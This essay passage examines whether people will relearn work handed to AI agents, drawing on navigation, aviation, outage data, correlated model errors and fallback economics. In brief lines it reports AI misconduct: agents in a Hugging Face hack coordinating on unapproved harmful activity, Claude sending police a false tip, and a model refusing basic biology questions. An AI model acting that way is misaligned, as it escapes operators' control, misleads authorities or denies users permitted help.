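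Regulators of driverless cars have responded in the same way. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets. It says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Nobody had to relearn anything, because most people on Californian freeways still drive themselves and a passenger who wanted to take the freeway could hire a human driver.

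The order was easy to issue partly for that reason. A regulator can take a machine off the road with little disruption when plenty of people can still do its job. If most Californians had stopped learning to drive, the same order would have left them without a way to get around, and the state would have had to choose between tolerating the cars' mistakes and teaching people to drive first. Restricting a machine early may therefore remove the pressure to preserve the skill that later restrictions depend on.

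The binding rule on hand flying followed fatal crashes, but none of these accidents is known to have killed anyone. These accidents are therefore weak evidence of how regulators would respond to a disaster. The Colgan crash led to more training even though automation had probably not eroded the captain's skill. If an agent's mistake killed people while a doctor or engineer was formally supervising the agent, investigators might well criticise the supervisor, and a training rule could follow whether or not the supervisor could have prevented the mistake.

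### Campaigns against AI

The signatories of the June 2026 open letter campaigned to get a machine back. Campaigners on the other side have usually wanted to limit AI's development or use, and their best-known demands would not make anyone practise an old skill.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures. The pause would have covered future models, so signatories could go on using existing ones every day.

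New York City's public schools, the largest school system in the United States, had blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks two months earlier. They dropped the restriction that May. Locking up phones makes a classroom quieter immediately, but blocking a chatbot on a school's network still lets students use one for homework, where much of the practice happens.

In 2023, about 11,500 Hollywood writers in the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios cannot require writers to use AI, and AI output does not count as literary material, which protects writers' credit and pay. The writers organised to keep control of their work before they had lost the ability to do it, so they had nothing to relearn. Continuing to write also gives them the regular practice that navigators and pilots have to schedule.

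The writers had a union that could act for all of them, but many other workers face a similar coordination problem without one. A programmer who is the only one to give up AI may look slow next to colleagues who use it, particularly at companies that rank employees by their AI use. Programmers might all prefer a workplace where everyone wrote some code by hand each week, just as many parents would prefer a class without smartphones. But some programmers enjoy working with agents, and each gains from finishing work sooner even if nobody else does, so it is unclear whether most would vote for such a rule.

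Researchers could help answer this with the method Bursztyn and colleagues used for social media. They could ask programmers or students how much they would need to be paid to give up AI for a month on their own, then how much if everyone around them gave it up too. If the price fell sharply or became negative, AI would be creating the kind of trap that led parents to make pledges. If the price barely changed, people would be using AI mainly because it helped them, and few would sign a pledge.

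### Can people still check the work?

Toyota's managers brought back hand production because they feared losing the understanding they needed to improve their machines. A company that uses AI agents could have the same worry about software, research or accounts that its staff approve but did not produce.

Some evidence suggests that people's understanding is incomplete. Forrester advised companies to find out which AI models their vendors had built into each tool, chatbot and development process, which suggests that some don't already know. An employer that doesn't know this can't tell which of its tasks would stop if a particular model disappeared, and so can't tell which human skills it would need. The gap was different in the Philadelphia case, where the people who wrote the model's instructions understood many of the things it might do wrong but missed one, and the mistake went unnoticed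 for about two months.

People can still judge some of what AI produces. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of Fable 5's return, users complained that it had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions. Anthropic had in fact sent some routine coding tasks to an older model. Users may have noticed partly because they were looking for changes after the dispute, and a missing answer is easier to notice than a subtly wrong one.

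The most relevant skill is finding errors, and this is where programmers who had learned with AI fell furthest behind in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. That result came from a short test with an unfamiliar code library, so it does not show that experienced engineers can no longer check code in their own field. It does suggest that people who let agents write their code will, over time, become less able to review it.

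Toyota had a stronger motive to keep manual skills than most companies that use AI agents. It built and improved its own production lines, so its managers benefited directly from workers who understood forging. Most companies that use an AI agent neither build it nor expect to improve it. They are like drivers who use a navigation app and don't need to know how it draws its maps. But companies are still responsible for what they sell. Banks and hospitals also have to explain their decisions to regulators, so they have the best reason to keep people who could do the work themselves, at least on a sample of cases.

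Companies are also less likely to respond with hand work because they can apply more AI to the problem. Anthropic searched through 481 million transcripts, far more than people could read, and an engineer who cannot follow an agent's code can ask a second agent to explain it. The explanation may be good enough to get the product working and still be wrong, and the engineer may be unable to tell without the skill that is fading.

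### Reasons the triggers may be weaker

The harm from fading skills may be too gradual for anyone to react to. A navigator who cannot find the ship's position knows it within a day, but a doctor who misses a growth usually learns nothing from the examination. Consider the fall in detection at the Polish clinics, from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Even if it was entirely due to lost skill, how long would one doctor need to notice it? For a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall of that size at the usual 5 percent significance level:

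examinations needed = 7.84 × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 820

The doctor would need about 820 examinations before the change and 820 after it. Before AI arrived, the 19 doctors did 795 in three months, or about 42 each. At that pace, one doctor would need almost five years of records from each period. A hospital that pools its doctors' results can find out much sooner, but only if it measures unaided performance. It still has to rule out other causes, as the argument over the Polish study shows.

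This seems to me the most convincing reason to expect few reversals.

Its one weakness is that people do not always wait for good evidence. The Navy gave its quartermasters more celestial training after collisions that a sextant could not have prevented. A single dramatic failure could prompt a hospital or regulator to order unaided practice even if nobody had shown that skills were declining.

Agents also take over many tasks at once, so no single skill stands out. An admiral could order ships to practise celestial navigation, and every captain knew what that meant. An order to practise office work would be too vague to follow, and a manager who tried to list the separate skills might find hundreds, most of them not worth keeping.

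This argument is much weaker for professions that already define and test their skills. Colonoscopy has a detection rate, and the security experts who signed the June letter were concerned about one ability, finding software flaws before attackers do. Professions like these could write a clear rule for practice without AI. People in general managerial and clerical work are more likely to lose their skills without anyone deciding whether to keep them.

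### Reasons they may be stronger

A few companies supply the most capable models, and the June order showed how quickly a government can remove one. Having several suppliers helps only if they fail at different times. Suppose a business can switch between three, each unavailable 1 percent of the time for unrelated reasons:

all three unavailable = 0.01³ = 0.000001, or about 32 seconds a year

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a network failure or a government order, also stops all three for 0.1 percent of the time:

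time lost to the shared cause = 0.001 × 8,760 hours ≈ 9 hours a year

The numbers are invented, but they show why shared causes matter more than the number of suppliers. The Cloudflare fault was a shared cause, since it disrupted two leading chatbots at once, but the June order left every other model available. Open models also weaken the case for a human fallback, since no supplier can remotely switch off a copy running on a customer's own computers. That case is therefore strongest where a few hours without AI would be dangerous, and much weaker in an ordinary office.

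The sextant's supporters in the Navy worried most about hostile attack, which could also interrupt AI services. The events of June are only indirect evidence for this, because the government, rather than attackers, took Fable 5 down, fearing what attackers might do with it.

The security experts' response also points away from re-skilling. They wanted the strongest models back because they expected attackers to use AI too, and a person searching code by hand would be too slow. Navigators can use a sextant when an enemy jams GPS because the jamming does not require them to work faster. Some security staff would still need to work unaided if an attack disabled their own AI, but that is a reason to keep a small trained group and give everyone else better-protected machines.

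AI is also being adopted much faster than satellite navigation was. The Navy stopped teaching the fleet celestial navigation about a decade after GPS became accurate to within feet. Three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic described it as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", although far fewer can have used it by then. Zocdoc told its engineers to stop writing code soon after seeing what new models could do.

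When people stop practising that abruptly, an employer has a better chance of noticing the change, because it still has recent records and staff who remember the old way. It also has plenty of teachers, because most of the programmers who learned to code without AI are still working, whereas the Navigation Foundation's experts were in their eighties when the Navy wanted to revive celestial navigation. But the programmers would need to keep practising, because their accuracy would fade within months.

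## When an AI agent fails, does a person or another machine take over?

Keeping programmers in practice takes time, and their employer may not need them as a backup. Every electronic substitute for GPS has gaps that a ship's crew may have to fill, but a business whose AI agent fails can often switch to another model within minutes. The ease of switching is the main reason to doubt that even a serious trigger would lead people to relearn work they have given to AI agents.

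### What practice has to be worth

A fallback skill works like insurance. An employer pays for practice every year and benefits only when the agent fails, so practice is worth its price if:

chance of failure × loss that practised people would prevent > cost of practice

Suppose a company's agent processes customers' orders. All the figures here are invented. Each year there is a 10 percent chance of a long failure, which would cost the company $2 million. Staff who are in practice could process 60 percent of the orders by hand and save $1.2 million. To stay in practice, 20 people each spend four hours a month on it, and their time is worth $80 an hour:

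expected saving = 0.10 × $1,200,000 = $120,000 a year

cost of practice = 20 × 4 × 12 × $80 = $76,800 a year

Practice pays on these figures, but any one of three changes would reverse the result:

| Change | Expected saving | Cost of practice | Does practice pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120,000 | $76,800 | Yes |
| Failures become half as likely | $60,000 | $76,800 | No |
| The agent's lead grows, and an hour spent supervising it is worth $160 | $120,000 | $153,600 | No |
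| A second model can take over in nine failures out of ten | $12,000 | $76,800 | No |

As the agent's lead over the staff grows, the cost of practice rises more than the saving from it. If the agent triples its output, a failure costs $6 million and the staff can process only 20 percent of the orders by hand. That is as many orders as before, so they still save $1.2 million. But each hour of practice now takes them away from more valuable work.

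The second model makes the biggest difference because the company now needs its staff only when both models fail. Practice would be worth its cost only if the second model were unavailable in more than 64 percent of the first model's failures ($76,800 ÷ $120,000).

AI services fail often. Ookla, which tracks internet outages, counted 51 days of significant disruption in early 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla*. Claude accounted for 39 of them, Gemini for seven, Microsoft's Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. The disruption on any of those days may have lasted only an hour or two. Claude customers still have good reason to keep a backup, but because the other services had far fewer days of disruption, the obvious backup is another AI supplier rather than a person.

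### A model of the human fallback

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, work out how much an employer would invest in workers' skill if people were the only backup. Their model covers two periods. In each, the firm chooses how much of the work to route through a worker:

output when the AI works = α + δh(s − α)

output when the AI fails = s

Here α is the share of a standard workload that the AI completes correctly, and s is the share the worker would complete alone. The worker's engagement, h, runs from 0 to 1 and includes careful review as well as hands-on work. δ is how strongly the worker's involvement affects the result. If the AI completes 90 percent, the worker would complete 60 percent, δ is 0.5 and h is 0.4, output falls from 0.90 to 0.84.

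Singh and colleagues concentrate on workers who are worse than the AI, so engaging them always lowers output today. The firm may do it anyway because engagement builds skill for later, while idle workers lose theirs. To keep a worker's skill constant, the firm needs:

h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

π is the chance that the AI fails, φ is the speed of learning and γ the speed of skill loss. In two of their illustrations, Singh and colleagues set φ at 0.5 and γ at 0.3. With those values, a worker whose AI fails 45 percent of the time needs an engagement of 57 percent, and one whose AI fails 5 percent of the time needs 92 percent. Workers get less practice from a reliable machine, so they need more engagement to make up for it. But the firm also has less reason to pay for that engagement, because it expects to need the worker less often.

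A firm whose workers cannot leave aims for just enough skill to cover a failure. It engages its least skilled workers most, since they have the most to learn and their wages rise least as they improve. The AI's future capability does not affect this decision because, as in the orders example, the worker saves the same amount of work in a failure however good the AI was.

Workers who change jobs take their skill with them, and the next employer benefits without having paid for it. Wages in the main model depend only on skill, so neither firm can outbid the other. If workers care little about what a job will teach them, firms invest no more in their skill than they would if workers could not leave, and typically less. In one numerical example with two identical firms, one builds its workers' skill and earns 7.465 per worker, while the other builds none and earns 7.732. A training rule that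 covered every employer, as the rule on manual flying covers US airlines, would remove the second firm's advantage.

Worker mobility can also increase a firm's investment in skills. If workers choose jobs for the skills they will gain, a firm can attract them by keeping them engaged. It then concentrates on its better workers, those just below the AI's level, because engaging them reduces output only slightly and they gain the most from extra skill. A junior employee might be the cheapest to train as a fallback but could get the least practice.

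The model assumes that an idle worker loses a lot of skill if they are far less capable than the AI, but hardly any if they are nearly as good. This is questionable because studies of skill decay link the loss to time without practice and to the kind of task, and give no reason to expect it to depend on how good the machine is.

The model also leaves out two things that matter more here. The first is a second AI that could take over when the AI fails, since only the worker can do so in the model. Adding one would work much like making failures rarer, so the firm would engage its workers less and might stop altogether. Leaving it out therefore makes human skill look more valuable than it is. The second omission is hidden mistakes, because the model assumes everyone can see a failure. While the AI seems to be working, a worker who is worse than the AI can only lower average output and never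 earns the firm anything by catching a serious mistake, which makes human skill look less valuable than it is.

### Backups that fail together

A business has several possible substitutes for a failed agent, and they protect it against different things:

| What goes wrong | Rival supplier's model | Same supplier's older model | Open model on the business's own computers | Practised people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
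| A supplier withdraws one model | Works | Usually works | Works | Can take over |
| A supplier's whole service goes down | Works, unless the two share equipment | Fails | Works | Can take over |
| An attacker disables the business's own network | Out of reach | Out of reach | Probably fails | Can take over some work on paper |
| The agent makes a mistake without anyone noticing | May repeat it | May repeat it | May repeat it | May notice it |
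| A regulator bans AI from the task | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed | The only option |

The US government's June 2026 order was a problem of the first kind, and customers had many other models to choose from. Open models protect best against supplier problems, but a business that runs one needs suitable computers and may have to accept weaker results.

Rival services can share equipment without their customers knowing. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that OpenAI blamed a routing error that began at about 7:43 Pacific time and took about half an hour to fix, while Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem that ended by 9:16. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "compute partners"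 (Xinhua, 2026; Bell, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, 2026).

Anthropic had announced in May that it would use all the computing capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, also in Memphis. The Memphis fault may have taken down Claude as well as Grok, but Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause. If the fault did take down both, a customer who kept Grok as a backup for Claude was depending on the same site for both services.

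The outages also affected programming tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Grok's outage lasted longest, at three hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Both that outage and the Cloudflare fault of 2025 were short enough for most businesses to wait out.

Different models can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, while picking among the wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33 percent of the time. The more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of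 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that some of this agreement may only reflect how hard the questions are. Two unrelated models will both do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones, so how excessive their agreement looks depends on how much agreement a researcher expects from independent models. The objection matters for explaining why models agree, but a business that wants one model to check another has the same problem whatever the explanation, because the checker will miss the mistakes that both models make.

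Suppose an agent gets 50 of 1,000 orders wrong, a second model also gets half of those wrong, and it makes the same mistake in 60 percent of those cases:

mistakes on which both models agree = 50 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 15

The second model disagrees with the agent on the other 35, so it is still a useful checker. But if the two models' errors were unrelated, fewer than one mistake would get past both.

Choosing different kinds of models helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by how well their answers to the same prompts compressed together, which indicates how much structure the answers share. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, the groups that differed most on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou also point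 to the 2026 hack of Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused, so adding more agents of the same kind would not have been a safeguard.

An attack on a business's own network could cut off every outside model and disable the computers that run a local one. In *Manual Procedures As Protection Against Cyber Threats* (2015), Herb Lin, a cybersecurity researcher at Stanford, argued for training people to keep working during this kind of attack. He was responding to the news that the Naval Academy was teaching celestial navigation again. He recalled Eligible Receiver, a surprise military exercise in 1997 that revealed serious weaknesses in the Defense Department's computer systems. Afterwards, a Navy captain told him that the first thing he would do back at sea was run drills on his cruiser to see how the crew coped without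 electronics. Lin thought the armed forces should do this on a much larger scale, and that ground troops should practise with paper maps and compasses.

Lin's argument applies to any organisation that must keep working during an attack, such as a hospital. It holds even if people are worse than the machine, because the alternative is no work at all. But while a few officers with a sextant can find a ship's position, the staff of a business cannot do all the work its agents do in a day. In the orders example, once the agent had tripled its output, the staff could process only one order in five. In a drill like the captain's, they would learn which orders to handle first and whether they could find the customers' details with the computers off.

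### Can people judge work they no longer do?

Another machine can replace a failed agent, but somebody has to notice that it has failed. The strongest argument for hands-on practice is that people need the skill to judge an agent's work as well as to take it over. O'Donnell gave the same reason for teaching navigators the old methods: they would notice when the electronic chart was wrong. If this is right, the company in the example benefits from practice all year, not only during a long failure.

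With a second model available, practice saved the company $12,000 a year and cost $76,800. Suppose each wrong order that reaches a customer costs $10,000:

extra mistakes that staff must catch = ($76,800 − $12,000) ÷ $10,000 ≈ 6.5 a year

Practice would therefore pay for itself if it helped the staff catch seven more mistakes a year that both models had missed. That should be easy for a company that processes thousands of orders, provided practice does make its staff better at spotting mistakes.

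Customers would have trouble telling whether a firm's staff were practised at catching AI mistakes, because AI can make anyone's work look polished. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, suggests that a firm could prove its staff's skill by promising to pay for any mistake that gets through. Suppose the AI makes 20 mistakes a year at each of two firms. Practised staff at the first catch 16, and unpractised staff at the second catch 6. At $10,000 a mistake, the promise costs the first firm $40,000 a year and the second $140,000, so only the first may be willing to make it.

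Insurers could then have a reason to care about practice. A firm's promise is worth only as much as the money backing it, and an insurer that provides the money can inspect training logs, drills and staff rosters, which customers never see. In Bauer's model, extra insurance money without inspections does not widen the range of jobs for which customers can use the promise to tell good firms from bad ones. This result is theoretical, and Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm, which might gain from such inspections. But insurers could require practice without waiting for government action, and they are already rewriting their policies. Some began offering large amounts of AI liability cover in 2025 and 2026, while standard business policies began to exclude damage from generative AI.

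How much practice a reviewer needs is much less clear. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) uses a formula like the one in the human-fallback model to estimate that people must stay engaged in 92 percent of the work in radiology, where it assumes the AI fails in 10 percent of cases, and 75 percent in software, where it assumes the AI fails in 30 percent. If engagement meant doing the work by hand, firms would lose most of the benefit of using AI. But the formula assumes that people learn only from the AI's failures. If they also learn by reviewing its successes, they need to stay engaged in less of the work. In the research on skill decay, even occasional use of a skill helped people keep their accuracy, so it doesn't suggest that they must do nearly all of a task to stay good at it.

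Whether reviewing maintains a skill probably depends on how people do it. Bauer cites an experiment in which inexperienced readers of medical images fell from 79.7 percent correct to 19.8 percent when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They reviewed every image but mostly accepted what the AI suggested. A reviewer who writes down an answer before seeing the AI's gets practice and provides an independent opinion. Singh and colleagues list this among the methods that institutions use, along with AI-free settings and a minimum number of unaided cases before staff may use AI. The oil company Shell requires employees early in their careers to frame a problem themselves before turning to AI. These methods slow the work, so a firm might use them on a sample of cases.

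Even a practised reviewer becomes less useful as the agent pulls ahead. Suppose an agent answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 99 percent of them right. A person answers the same questions alone and gets 80 percent right, and their mistakes are unrelated:

agent's mistakes that the person catches = 10 × 0.80 = 8

false alarms = 990 × 0.20 = 198

The person disagrees with the agent 206 times and is right in 8 of those cases, about 4 percent. If the person overruled the agent each time they disagreed, the number of wrong answers would rise from 10 to 200. If the agent were right only 90 percent of the time, the person would be right in about 31 percent of disagreements. The person is equally skilled in both cases, but a disagreement is much stronger evidence that the agent is wrong when the agent is less accurate.

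Margondai and colleagues review a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone. Singh and colleagues note that this happened especially when the AI outperformed the person. Most of the experiments used simpler systems than today's, so the size of the effect may have changed. People reviewing an AI's work are also harder to motivate when it makes few errors. Singh and colleagues describe a model by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping people vigilant over a very reliable AI becomes so expensive that a firm may prefer a less reliable one.

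The 206 disagreements are still useful if a simple test can settle them. For example, a hospital could repeat the scan in those cases, about a fifth of the total, and find 8 of the agent's 10 mistakes. Practice would then be worth keeping up even though the agent was far better than the person. Without such a test, the staff would have no good way to tell the 8 real mistakes from the 198 false alarms.

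Some checks need much less skill than the work itself. An engineer can run a program they could not have written and see whether it produces the right totals. But another program can often run the same check, so the need for such checks is a weak reason for the engineer to practise coding by hand. Other mistakes are obvious to anyone who knows what the work is for. When Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a killing, a person with no police training would have seen the problem by comparing the tip with the web page.
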